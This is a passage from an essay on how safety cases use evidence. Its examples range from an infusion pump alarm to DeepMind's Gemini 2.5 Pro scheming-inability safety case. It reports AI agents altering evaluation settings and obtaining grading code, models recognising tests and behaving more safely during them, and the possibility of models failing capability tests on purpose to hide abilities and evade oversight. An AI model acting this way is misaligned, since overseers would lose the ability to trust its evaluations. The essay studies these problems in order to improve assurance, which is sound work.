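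The developer can write new requests for its refusal tests after training, keep them private, and compare the results on the new and old requests. A much lower refusal rate on the new ones suggests contamination, provided they are equally hard to refuse.

### When the system recognises the test

In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. Investigators could look for the code responsible because somebody had written it, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it, and then there would be no such code to find.

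In a study that the UK AI Security Institute published in October 2026, newer Claude models said more often than older ones that they were being tested. Such remarks are an imperfect guide to whether recognising a test changed a model's behaviour, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and behave as it would have done anyway.

The developer can learn more by changing the clues and keeping the task the same. They could run half the attempts in a network with names like "target-1", and half in one with realistic names, old emails and untidy files. If the model refuses or fails much more often in the first network, the clues are affecting its behaviour, and the results from that network are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. If there is no difference, the model may be behaving consistently, or it may have recognised both networks as tests.

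A model that can act on its surroundings may also interfere with a test. OpenAI has reported that in July 2026 some of its agents altered evaluation settings and obtained private grading code. The developer can keep the grading program and settings on a separate computer, and store the records where the model cannot change them. It should then ask somebody to try to break through this separation, because the claim that the model cannot reach the grader needs testing like any other claim of inability.

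Hawkins and colleagues believe that the integrity of evidence is generally easier to argue for than its appropriateness to the claim. That is plausible for the pump, where the engineers can test a timer against a more accurate one. It is much less plausible for an AI model's behaviour under test, because nobody has a reliable record of how the model behaves when it believes it is not being tested.

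### The wrong version

A test of the wrong version could be considered irrelevant or badly produced. Hawkins and Kelly treat the version as a matter of relevance. A year later, Hawkins and colleagues listed testing a different version by mistake as a way that testing fails, and they treated using the correct version of a design document as a matter of trustworthiness.

Both answers can be right, because there are two different mistakes. If the report gives the version as 4.1 and an engineer cites it for version 4.2, the technicians did their work properly and the report is true but irrelevant. If the technicians installed 4.1 by accident and the report gives the version as 4.2, the report appears to fit the claim but is false.

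Sun and Kelly (2012), in *Elaborating the Concept of Evidence in Safety Cases*, separate source data from "evidence assertions", the minimal statements that people draw from the data. For the alarm tests, one assertion would be that version 4.2 sounded the alarm on time in 46,050 blockages. The item's fit with the claim depends on how this assertion relates to the claim, while its trustworthiness depends on whether the assertion is true.

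The engineers can ask whether a careful reader with only the report and the claim could notice the mistake. If so, they need to read the report more carefully or use a different one. If not, they need evidence about the process, such as a digital fingerprint of the software, calculated and recorded by the rig before each run. If the report doesn't identify the software version, they can't tell which problem they have.

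Meta's Llama 4 models show how easily the two problems merge. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Meta entered a specially tuned "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick in the LM Arena ranking that differed substantially from the version it released. Somebody who knew this could have dismissed the score as irrelevant to the released model, while anyone else would have been wrong about which model LM Arena had tested. *The Benchmark Trap* quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. A safety case assembled in that way could contain a favourable result for every claim even though no single model had achieved them all.

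Under either heading, somebody has to check both the citation and the installation. Otherwise the pump may go unchecked, because whoever writes the safety case checks only the label and the laboratory assumes that the label is right.

### Evidence about evidence

The engineers trust the alarm report because a calibration certificate shows that the timer is accurate. They trust the certificate because they believe the calibration laboratory is competent, and they believe that because an accreditation body inspected the laboratory. Somebody could then ask why the inspectors should be trusted. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), guidance from the consultancy Adelard, warns that evidence about evidence "could get horribly recursive".

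Graydon and Holloway (2015), in *"Evidence" Under a Magnifying Glass*, point out that a developer could replace any item of evidence with further argument. General models of informal argument give no clear guidance on when to stop doing this. Other fields have had to decide for themselves, and Graydon and Holloway cite the law, which has its own practical rules about evidence.

Safety engineers have several ways to decide when to stop questioning an item of evidence. One is to stop at whatever would be accepted by the opponent imagined by McCardel and colleagues, who might question the timer but not the laws of thermodynamics. Hawkins and colleagues continue until no reasonable observer would deny that the item offers positive evidence. Positive evidence can still be very weak, so they also require the developer to show that the remaining doubts are acceptable.

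Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a commercial word processor that engineers used to write the pump's design document and that might have corrupted the text. They do not ask for a safety case for the word processor, arguing that nobody has reported such faults and that testing and analysis of the finished pump would reveal a serious error in the document. They also say that the effort spent on a doubt should reflect how much risk it poses, and accept that in a large safety case the developer may have to concentrate on the most important steps.

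Developers can save further work by arguing a shared point once. If the same laboratory calibrated every instrument, Adelard's guidance allows one claim about trustworthiness to cover the whole safety case. That claim then matters more, because a mistake at the laboratory would affect every measurement. Some engineers put all material about trustworthiness in a separate confidence argument.

The figures for the test rig can help engineers decide when to stop checking it. The engineers began with a 2% chance that the rig could not register a late alarm. Suppose the deliberate delay would reveal this fault 95% of the time. If the rig passes, the chance that it has this fault falls to about 0.1%, and the bad pump's chance of a clean report falls from 3% to 1.1%. A perfect check of the rig could reduce the latter only to 1%, because the engineers tested a limited number of blockages. They would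 then gain more from testing further blockages than from checking the rig again.

When an AI developer doubts an item of evidence, adding another layer of similar checks may help very little. A model that recognises the original test may also recognise the test designed to find out whether it does, and a second AI grader may share the first one's mistakes. The developer has to find a check that could fail for different reasons, or record the doubt in the safety case as an assurance deficit.

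## Repairing, combining and weighing evidence

Evidence for a real claim usually falls short on at least one of the three questions. Hawkins and Kelly's flow chart shows engineers what to do next, depending on whether the answer to a question is "no" or "not sure".

### More evidence or a smaller claim

If the answer is "no", the engineers need to find more primary evidence (evidence that supports the safety claim directly) or choose a different claim, and then start again.

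Suppose the pump's engineers claim that the alarm *always* sounds within two seconds, and their evidence is the 46,050 test blockages without a late alarm. Testing cannot show "always", so this type of evidence is not enough to support the claim. They could add a timing analysis. Hawkins and Kelly call this evidence diversity, and require the new item to show something that the existing evidence cannot. Another 46,050 blockages on the same rig would not meet that requirement. The timing analysis does, because it covers every path through the code. It leaves out the sensor and loudspeaker, which the tests cover.

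The engineers could instead claim that the alarm is late in fewer than one blockage in ten thousand. The tests support this claim, but someone would then have to show that the rate is tolerable. Hawkins and Kelly expect that engineers will mostly adjust a claim's context and assumptions rather than its substance.

If the AI developer discovers that the trials left out a tool that customers can connect, it could block the tool and limit the claim to the model without it, instead of repeating the trials. This is a fair repair if the block works, but the developer needs separate evidence that it does. If the developer narrows the claim without blocking the tool, the claim will describe a system that nobody is deploying.

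If the answer is "not sure", the engineers look for backing evidence, which shows that the primary evidence is sound and relevant. For example, if an analysis used data that did not come from the real system, the backing would show why those data are representative. If the analysis assumed partitioning, the backing would show how the system's architecture guarantees it. If the engineers can't find suitable backing, they treat the answer as a no.

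Weaver and colleagues expect that a leaf claim will usually need both primary evidence and backing evidence. For example, the figures from a timing analysis are primary evidence, while records showing that the figures belong to the delivered version and that competent people produced them are backing evidence.

Once every answer is yes, the engineers write down why the evidence is sufficient. For the alarm, they might write that the timing analysis rules out late responses by the software, that the blockage tests cover the sensor and loudspeaker, that a deliberate delay showed the rig can detect a late alarm, and that nobody has tested pumps more than five years old. An assessor can disagree with any part of this explanation, whereas a list of two reports would give them much less to evaluate.

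### Keeping confidence arguments separate

A single test report can come with backing such as calibration certificates, training records, audits and the history of the test software. Hawkins recommends keeping this backing out of the main argument, which he calls the risk argument. Everything in the risk argument must play a direct role in the chain of causes leading to a hazard. The reasons for believing the risk argument go into separate confidence arguments, and a small marker on the diagram shows which link each one supports.

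In Hawkins's infusion pump example, one objection is that the design document may not match the pump the factory makes. In the confidence argument, the reply is that qualified engineers wrote the document, independent reviewers checked it, and the company manages its documents rigorously. None of this prevents an overdose, so it does not belong among the claims about overdoses.

Hawkins separates the two kinds of argument mainly for readability. Safety cases that mix them tend to be long and rambling, and readers struggle to find how the developer controls each hazard. Separation also makes padding harder, because each confidence argument has to address a particular doubt.

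Separating the risk argument from the confidence arguments also makes it easier to notice when backing has replaced primary evidence. If nobody has tested the alarm with a low battery, ten certificates for the test rig don't help. In a mixed argument, the claim could still look well supported because so many documents are cited under it. The disadvantage of separation is that a busy assessor may read the risk argument and never open the confidence arguments, where the weakest evidence may be.

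Backing does not counter evidence that a claim is false. Hawkins separates "undercutting" challenges, which cast doubt on whether the evidence supports the claim, from "rebuttals", which support the opposite conclusion. The suspicion that the timer is inaccurate is an undercutting challenge, and a calibration certificate can resolve it. A recorded late alarm is a rebuttal, and the same certificate strengthens it, because an accurate timer means the alarm really was late. The engineers then have to change the pump or the claim, unless they can show the record is wrong. Hawkins advises keeping a history of such challenges and their answers, but outside the main view.

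### When two items count as two

Several items of evidence can support a claim in two ways. In *Combining Software Evidence* (2005), Weaver, Despotou and colleagues borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Trudy Govier. Support is *linked* if each item deals with a different part of the claim and the argument fails if any item is missing. It is *convergent* if each item supports the whole claim separately. They advise against mixing the two in one step, because readers then can't tell whether the argument would fail if an item were lost.

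When support is linked, confidence in the claim tends to fall as the number of parts grows. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, suggest two ways to calculate the combined confidence. For example, a claim might rest on three lower claims and a fourth claim that those three are enough, with the engineers 95% confident in each of the four. Multiplying gives 0.95⁴, or 81%, but assumes that the four are independent. Adding up the doubts gives 4 × 5% = 20%, so confidence is at least 80% however the four are related. At 90% confidence in each, the two methods give 66% and 60%.

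Convergent support can raise confidence, provided that the items are unlikely to be wrong together. Weaver and colleagues' earlier paper described two kinds of independence. Items are conceptually independent if they depend on different underlying theories, as static analysis and testing do. They are mechanistically independent if they apply a theory by different means, such as running tests on a desktop computer and on the real hardware. The paper ranks the combinations, strongest first:

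| Independence | Example for the pump's alarm |
|---|---|
| Conceptual and mechanistic | A timing analysis, and blockage tests on the assembled pump |
| Conceptual only | A timing analysis and a set of tests, both planned from one tool's map of the paths through the code |
| Mechanistic only | Tests on a desktop computer, and tests on the pump's own processor |
| None | The same tests, run twice on the same rig |

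If the map in the second row leaves out a path, the analysis and the tests will both miss it.

Weaver and colleagues propose that a safety-critical claim needs at least two items of evidence, which must be conceptually independent and should preferably be mechanistically independent too. One item is enough for a "safety-related" claim, meaning one whose failure cannot cause a hazard unless another such claim also fails. They offer this rule as a more logical alternative to integrity levels.

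A rule that only counts items of evidence is easier to check, but two weak items can satisfy it. Items that depend on different theories can also share a mistake. For example, the timing analysis and the blockage tests both take the two-second limit from the same requirement. If patients actually need the alarm within one second, both will support an unsafe pump.

The rule is harder to satisfy for the cyberattack claim. Another 500 failed attempts by an outside laboratory are mechanistically independent at best, because both sets of results depend on people getting the model to perform as well as it can.

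Standish (2020) tried a more elaborate way of choosing diverse evidence on several British defence projects, and reports in *Enhancing Current Software Safety Assurance Practice to Increase System Mission Effectiveness* that a diverse set of evidence can achieve the same level of compliance as following a complete development process. This is useful to a project with old or bought-in software, but compliance does not measure how safe the software is.

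### The likelihood ratio

How much should a passed test reassure anyone? That depends on how much more probable the pass is if the claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(pass | claim true) / P(pass | claim false).

Updating a belief means writing it as odds and multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, so a ratio of 19 gives odds of 19 to 1, or 95%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, even if the test report looks impressive.

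The following numbers are invented. If a test campaign is sound, it passes with probability 0.95 when the claim is true and 0.05 when it is false, a ratio of 19. Now add a 10% chance of a hidden flaw, such as a timer that cannot register a late alarm, which makes the campaign pass regardless. The probabilities of a pass become

- claim true: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 = 0.955
- claim false: 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.145.

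The ratio falls from 19 to about 6.6, mostly because the chance that a bad system passes (the second line) has almost tripled.

A second campaign also passes. If its flaws are independent of the first one's, the ratios multiply to give about 43. If the two campaigns share a single possible flaw, because they use the same timer, the combined ratio is

(0.9 × 0.95² + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1) = 0.91225 / 0.10225 ≈ 8.9.

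| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One campaign, certainly sound | 19 | 95% |
| One campaign that may be flawed | 6.6 | 87% |
| Two campaigns with independent flaws | 43 | 98% |
| Two campaigns that share one flaw | 8.9 | 90% |

Two campaigns that share a timer are therefore worth less than half as much as one campaign that is certainly sound. Adding more campaigns cannot raise the ratio above 10, for the same reason that more blockages could not make up for a faulty rig.

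The cyberattack trials have a similar limit. Suppose (again with invented numbers) there is a 20% chance that a model that can complete the attack fails all the attempts because the testers didn't find the right prompt or tool. A model without the ability always fails. The ratio is then 1/0.2 = 5, whether the testers make 500 attempts or 5,000. If a second team with its own prompts and tools has a separate 20% chance of missing the ability, and the model fails for them too, the ratio rises to 25. But if the model would recognise both tests and fail them on purpose, the second team's result adds almost nothing.

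### When favourable evidence lowers confidence

Engineers often call each separate line of support for a claim a "leg". A two-legged argument should work like a system with a backup, which fails only when both parts fail. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood asked how far this idea could help with arguments. In *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) then studied an idealised example mathematically, with one leg from statistical testing and another from verification.

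Littlewood and Wright found that a favourable second leg can leave less confidence in the claim than the first leg alone. This can happen because a favourable result is also evidence about the assumptions behind it. In the invented example with the shared timer, ten passes in a row have a likelihood ratio of about 6.4, slightly less than that of a single pass. A good pump on a sound rig fails one campaign in twenty, so it has only a 60% chance of passing ten. A rig with the flaw passes everything, so an unbroken run of passes is a reason to suspect the rig.

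A proof can have the same effect. In another invented example, the claim is true of half of 4,000 projects. In a tenth of the projects, the written specification is so lax that any software would satisfy it. All the teams test their software against the specification, with the same probabilities as before, and then attempt a proof. When the specification is correct, the proof is difficult, so it succeeds for only 30% of the software that meets the specification and never for software that doesn't. A proof against a lax specification always succeeds.

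| | All projects | Tests passed | Tests passed and proof succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true, specification correct | 1,800 | 1,710 | 513 |
| Claim true, specification lax | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Claim false, specification correct | 1,800 | 90 | 0 |
| Claim false, specification lax | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Share in which the claim is true | 50% | 87% | 78% |

The successful proof lowers confidence from 87% to 78%, although it would have been conclusive under a correct specification. It removes all 90 bad projects with a correct specification, but it also removes 1,197 good ones and leaves every project with a lax specification. If the teams first rule out a lax specification, confidence is 95% after the tests and 100% after the proof.

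Bloomfield and Rushby retell a case from the statistician I. J. Good. Someone knows that the world contains either 100 black ravens and no others, or 1,000 black ravens and one white one. Both worlds also contain a million other birds. A bird picked at random turns out to be a black raven. This is about ten times as likely in the second world, so the black raven is strong evidence that *not* all ravens are black. Whether an observation supports a claim depends on what else might be true if the claim is false.

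### Measures of confirmation

Assessors commonly ask how probable the claim is, given the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby object that this probability can be high because the assessor believed the claim from the start. An assessor who was 95% sure before reading the test report and is 95.5% sure afterwards has learned very little from it. They recommend confirmation measures, which compare belief with and without the evidence. With C for the claim and E for the evidence, three of these are:

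- Keynes: log [P(C | E) / P(C)], the ratio of the later belief to the earlier one
- Eells: P(C | E) − P(C), the difference between them
- Good: log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)], the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

With the logarithm, contrary evidence has a negative score, irrelevant evidence scores zero, and independent items can simply be added together under Good's measure.

The measures can disagree. Suppose one item raises belief from 50% to 90% and another raises it from 1% to 5%. The first scores much higher on Eells's measure (40 points against 4) and higher on Good's (likelihood ratios of 9 and 5.2), but the second scores higher on Keynes's, because it multiplies belief by 5 and the first multiplies it by only 1.8. Bloomfield and Rushby aren't very troubled by this, since safety engineers usually want evidence strong enough that every measure will agree. They also see some value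 in using measures that require different judgements, because to use Good's, people have to consider how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false.

Evidence can strongly confirm a claim and still leave it improbable. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a medical test that detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people, so its likelihood ratio is 10. If 1% of the population has the disease, a person who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of having it. People asked for this probability answer 85% on average. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that these people are reporting how strongly the test supports the diagnosis instead of how probable the disease is.

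Assessors should also weigh how well the evidence supports the claim that matters. During the Second World War, American analysts counted bullet holes in aircraft that had returned from combat. The fuselage had 1.73 per square foot and the engines 1.11. Because all the aircraft in the sample had survived, the count showed that an aircraft could survive more hits to the fuselage, and Abraham Wald concluded that the armour should go where there were few holes rather than where there were many. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore separate a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". For the cyberattack, the measured claim is that the grader recorded no success in 500 attempts, and the useful claim is that the model lacks the ability.

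This suggests choosing evidence by looking for results that would be surprising if the claim were false, then for further results that would still be surprising after the first. In the example with the shared timer, someone who starts at 50% and has seen one pass should expect a second with 92% probability, so seeing it changes little. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that assessors use invented figures to develop a sense of how evidence combines, then make the real judgement in words instead of accepting or rejecting evidence by a rigid numerical threshold.

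### The dispute over calculated confidence

Others want to calculate confidence for a whole safety case. Barrett and colleagues see a need for some such measure because developers usually state the top claim as simply true, which the evidence seldom allows in practice. Nešić and colleagues (2021) describe the basic idea, which is to accept a claim once the calculated belief in it passes a set threshold. Weaver, Despotou and colleagues had preferred to express levels of assurance in words, because they thought safety arguments too large and subjective to quantify easily.

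Nair and colleagues use a method called evidential reasoning. It belongs to a family of techniques, derived from Dempster–Shafer theory, that let people leave part of their belief unassigned when they don't know. In their example, an assessor answers four questions about a hazard log, giving each answer a grade and a degree of confidence:

| Question | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did somebody other than the log's developer verify it? | Yes | 80% |
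| Does the log identify the manager to whom the team reports? | Absolutely | 100% |
| Are there attendance records for the hazard workshops? | Maybe | 50% |
| Is there information on the staff's competence? | Yes | 80% |

A program combines the answers and assigns 9.9% of the belief in the log's trustworthiness to "medium", 45.2% to "high" and 28.1% to "very high", leaving 16.8% as doubt. The method is attractive because a reader can see both the doubt and the answers that produced it.

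The last step of the calculation contains a mistake. Nair and colleagues summarise the result by its median, which they give as 9.9%, and conclude that the assessor has "medium" confidence in the log and "very low" confidence in the assessment. But 9.9% is the median of the five percentages, not of the belief assigned to the grades. Counted up from the lowest grade, the belief reaches its halfway point in "high", and 73% of it is in the top two grades.

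Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such techniques, including this one. Where possible, they reproduced the inventors' own examples, then changed the inputs and checked whether the answers still made sense. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. Two of the others had no worked example to reproduce, and the example for the third was unsuitable for the purpose. (Bloomfield and Rushby later wrote that all twelve had failed, which overstates the result.)

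Graydon and Holloway offer a counterexample to Nair and colleagues' method, in which everyone knows that two safety engineers are incompetent. The engineers work separately, a named manager has documented this, and there are records of their attendance at the workshops. Their long history of failure counts as "information on the competency of the personnel". An assessor can therefore answer "absolutely" four times, and the program will report very high confidence in the log.

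A technique by Ayoub, Chang and colleagues gave odd results for a system with 21 hazards. When Graydon and Holloway changed the evidence for one hazard from good to strongly unfavourable, the calculated support for the whole system's safety fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, because the good evidence about the other hazards hid the bad evidence. They then described nineteen of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and support dropped to 0.08.

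Graydon and Holloway also tried a third technique, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues. When they lowered confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell from 90% to 86%.

Defenders can reply that a method may work well in ordinary cases even if it fails in contrived ones. Graydon and Holloway accept that this is possible but want evidence, and there is little. The best they found was an experiment by Cyra and Górski in which 31 master's students judged short arguments. The method's answers differed from the students' by roughly one step on a five-point scale, about as much as the students' own answers varied when they repeated a judgement. Graydon and Holloway call this encouraging, but Cyra and Górski used the same data to set up and test the method, and nobody knew whether the students' judgements were right.

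In a 2014 survey by Nair and colleagues, six of nine safety experts agreed that the method would lead to more accurate assessments. In their later survey, 13 of 21 agreed or strongly agreed. The experts had watched a presentation about the method, and the surveys did not measure accuracy. The work involved is also a problem, because the method adds at least 51 boxes to the diagram for every item of evidence, and a large safety case may cite thousands of items.

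Bloomfield and Rushby think the failed techniques combine two jobs that should be done separately. Their alternative is to check first, by logic and judgement, that the argument is sound, and only then to calculate a probability. A sound argument is one in which every step follows, the evidence is strong enough and no serious objection is unanswered. This approach works well for the 21 hazards, because strongly unfavourable evidence about one of them would stop the process before any averaging began. It helps less with the incompetent engineers, because their high score comes from a badly worded question, which somebody would still have to notice.

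In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) have since presented a new method of calculation, which they call "simple, systematic and sound". The right test for it is still Graydon and Holloway's, which is whether typical assessors who use the method on typical safety cases reach trustworthy answers.

For now, the case against relying on a calculated total is stronger. A figure of 87% looks more precise than the judgements behind it, and few of the techniques include a way to decide whether 87% is enough to put a system into service. Small calculations are easier to defend. The engineers can't use the shared timer example to work out how safe their pump is, but they can use it to see that checking the timer is more useful than repeating the tests. That conclusion holds even with fairly large changes in the invented figures.

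### Has anybody tested the three questions?

Critics could ask the same of Hawkins and Kelly's method. In 2010 they reported encouraging case studies of their own and planned further validation. Nobody seems to have since compared the method with a standard's list or an ordinary checklist in a controlled study. Hawkins has a newer method for building whole safety cases, but he says that validation on more complex examples and use by independent developers are future work.

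The three questions are meant to help people find weaknesses in the evidence, a more modest aim than calculating a probability, so a critic can't refute them with one implausible answer. They could still fail in practice if engineers answer "yes" to everything or if two teams find completely different weaknesses in the same evidence.

Graydon and Holloway suggest three tests for the numerical techniques that would also suit the questions. Different people should reach similar results from the same argument. The results shouldn't depend on unimportant choices in how someone wrote the argument. Across many systems, those with better assessments should have fewer accidents. The last test would take decades and require access to confidential safety cases.

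The first experiment needs only volunteers and a few weeks. Researchers could put known faults into a set of evidence, such as a report on the wrong version, a timer that starts late and a proof with an impossible condition. Half the teams would look for the faults using the three questions, and the other half would use a checklist. Experiments of this kind on software inspection go back to the 1970s. The researchers should record false alarms and working hours as well as faults found, because a method that takes two days per leaf claim would be unusable on a safety case with a thousand such claims.

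## The three questions put to a published AI safety case

In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an AI model that Google has since replaced. They argue that even a model with aims its developers did not intend could covertly cause severe harm only if it had both stealth (getting around oversight) and situational awareness (working out and using the facts of its own deployment). They conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, mainly because it did poorly on sixteen tests, five of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

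Barrett and colleagues (2026) reviewed the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each gave about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. They used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield developed with Rushby. Bloomfield was one of the reviewers, so the team knew the method well but also had some interest in finding it useful. The team had limited contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Each reviewer read the case alone before the group discussed it. To counter the developer's likely bias, they set out to show that the system was *not* safe.

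They did not use Hawkins and Kelly's three questions, so the grouping of their findings under those questions here is not theirs.

### Can tests show that an ability is absent?

DeepMind relied almost entirely on testing. The reviewers object that the case contains no argument that testing alone is enough for so serious a claim. A model that has an ability but does not use it can fail a test in the same way as a model that lacks it. In other safety-critical industries, developers would add analysis, operating experience and evidence about how they built the system. The reviewers also note that DeepMind did not use interpretability methods to look for abilities that the tests missed.

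They also argue, less convincingly, that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which nobody can demonstrate by testing a system from the outside. That is right for a claim about how often a system fails, but DeepMind claimed that the model was unable to do something. Such a claim depends on whether the tests would have revealed the ability. With sixteen tests from one developer, it would be hard to rule out even a 5% chance that the tests missed it, which is a lot when the possible harm is severe.

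So tests can support the claim, but not by themselves. Under Hawkins and Kelly's method, DeepMind would have to add another type of evidence or make a weaker claim, for instance that the model does not reliably succeed at tasks like these.

The tests also matter only if severe harm requires the two abilities. For situational awareness, DeepMind labels its evidence "expert consensus" and cites two papers on whether the ability is necessary. Barrett and colleagues found that one, by Ajeya Cotra, supports the view that a model needs some situational awareness to scheme deliberately, but does not specify how much. The other, by Richard Ngo and colleagues, also discusses ways a model's behaviour can go wrong without any situational awareness. DeepMind cites three more papers on the level and kind of awareness required, but Barrett and colleagues found that these do not establish the level at which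 awareness becomes dangerous either.

Expert judgement is a reasonable type of evidence for this claim, since nobody can test every model that might one day cause harm. But even five papers that fully agreed would not establish a consensus if the people making the safety case had chosen them. To show one, DeepMind would need something like a survey of experts that included likely dissenters.

The claim about stealth has a similar gap. DeepMind reasons that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do so. The diagram of the argument lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence, but the reviewers found only a short analogy with employees in the paper. They offer two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million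 Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes.

CrowdStrike alone is enough to refute the claim as DeepMind worded it, because the wording makes no exception for accidents. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both events were accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument is about deliberate, covert action. DeepMind could limit the claim to deliberate harm, but it would then need evidence about people who have tried to cause harm and how oversight stopped them.

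### What the sixteen tests support

The reviewers weighed the results by the comparison behind a likelihood ratio, but gave their answers in words, on a scale from strong confirmation down to disconfirmation:

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| The model does worse than people on the stealth tests | Moderate |
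| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The evidence moderately supports narrow claims about the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly supports the claims about deployment that the safety case needs. Part of the problem is construct validity, because a model may fail an awareness test through poor planning or clumsy use of tools. The tests also have limited coverage, because a deployed model may have tools, permissions and a memory of earlier sessions that they left out.

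DeepMind ran the model with scaffolding that helped it plan and reflect, according to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The reviewers therefore overstate their point when they say, as they sometimes do, that DeepMind tested only the model itself. But scaffolding built for a test is still not the same as the tools and permissions that a company's staff would give the model.

The model did not fail every test. Google gave it 50 attempts at each. It never succeeded on eight of the eleven awareness tests, which means, with 95% confidence, that its success rate on each of them in that set-up is below about 6%. On another awareness test, it succeeded 42% of the time. On two of the five stealth tests it succeeded about 44% and 35% of the time, which Google describes as similar to human performance. The claim that the model does worse than people therefore depends on the other three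 stealth tests, and Google noted that its human results were very few and noisy.

Another question is whether tests on one version support conclusions about later ones. Google ran these tests on a preview dated 25 March and deliberately drew a conclusion about versions up to 17 June, twelve weeks later. DeepMind believes it sets its alert thresholds low enough that, if a model stays below them, the result also covers its successors until the next regular round of tests. It expected the safety case to hold for immediate successors within four months. The reviewers reply that DeepMind gave no measurable sign that would show the case had expired. They add that DeepMind is working to improve some of the abilities whose absence the case relies on, because a model that understands its situation and plans well is a better product.

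The case is for "internal deployment", but it does not specify whether that means DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It also does not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose a threshold.

These gaps cause practical problems in a hypothetical example from a follow-up by some of the same people, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). A robotics company wants to use Gemini 2.5 to write code and to rely on DeepMind's safety case as part of its own. It cannot, because it wants to keep losses below $10 million, a hundredth of the threshold that the reviewers had assumed for DeepMind, and because the case assumes Google's internal oversight, which customers do not get with the model. Because the case depends on this oversight, the follow-up suggests that DeepMind's argument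 was really about control, that is, that the model cannot cause severe harm *while people watch it in a certain way*. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also expect that arguments from inability will probably stop working for the most capable models.

### How far the results can be relied on

The reviewers' main worry about dependability is that the model may have failed the tests on purpose. DeepMind had listed this possibility but took no measures against it and did not explain why its conclusion still held. This is especially awkward because some of the tests measure the awareness a model would need to recognise a test and hide its ability.

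The reviewers fault the case for lacking a *proof* that the model was not holding back. That standard is too high, because no developer can currently supply such a proof, but DeepMind could have supplied some evidence. Google's technical report provides a little in reporting that the model often failed to reason through its situation or find a credible strategy, which looks more like inability than concealment. The model's partial successes are also slight evidence that it was not failing everything on purpose. Neither observation rules out that the model held back selectively.

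Other results give some reason for concern. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models sometimes correctly recognise a scenario as a test and then typically behave more safely. The tests measured how models choose to behave rather than what they can do, so they do not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro hid any ability.

Counting sixteen tests also overstates the strength of the evidence, because many of the tests overlap. Barrett and colleagues judge that nine of the eleven awareness tests check essentially the same thing, which leaves about three distinct tests. Suppose each distinct test has an even chance of missing a model that has the ability. Eleven independent tests would all miss it about once in 2,000 times, but three would all miss it one time in eight. Of the five stealth tests, the reviewers think that only two give meaningful support to DeepMind's claim,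 while two others give weak evidence against it.

### Was the weighing worth the trouble?

Two of the reviewers formally weighed the evidence. They found the process valuable because it made them look at each result from several angles, but they say "the outputs were not directly useful" and recommend the exercise only if time permits. They published no numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. A more precise total would not have settled the main disagreements, which were about what the tests measure and whether the results carry over to real use.

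When the reviewers pooled the doubts they had written down on first reading, they found that these already included many of the findings from their later structured analysis. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety assurance had spotted more. The team had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before, so they were not untrained readers, and the later analysis added detail and counterexamples. But the result suggests that several informed people reading separately can find a good share of the problems in far less than four person-months.

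### What DeepMind did well

The reviewers also praise the case for its clearly presented argument and thoughtful tests, and commend DeepMind for releasing the tests publicly. They consider DeepMind unusually open about the case's structure, its dependence on testing and its possible flaws. Their appendix lists twenty objections, ten of which DeepMind had already raised. Outsiders could criticise the case in such detail only because DeepMind had published it.

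The safety case may also not have been meant to justify deploying a model. The reviewers judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, though they admitted that they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or had published it as research. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework calls its approach to this kind of risk exploratory. If the case was research, some of the criticisms, such as the lack of a hazard log and numerical risk targets, concern things it was not meant to provide.

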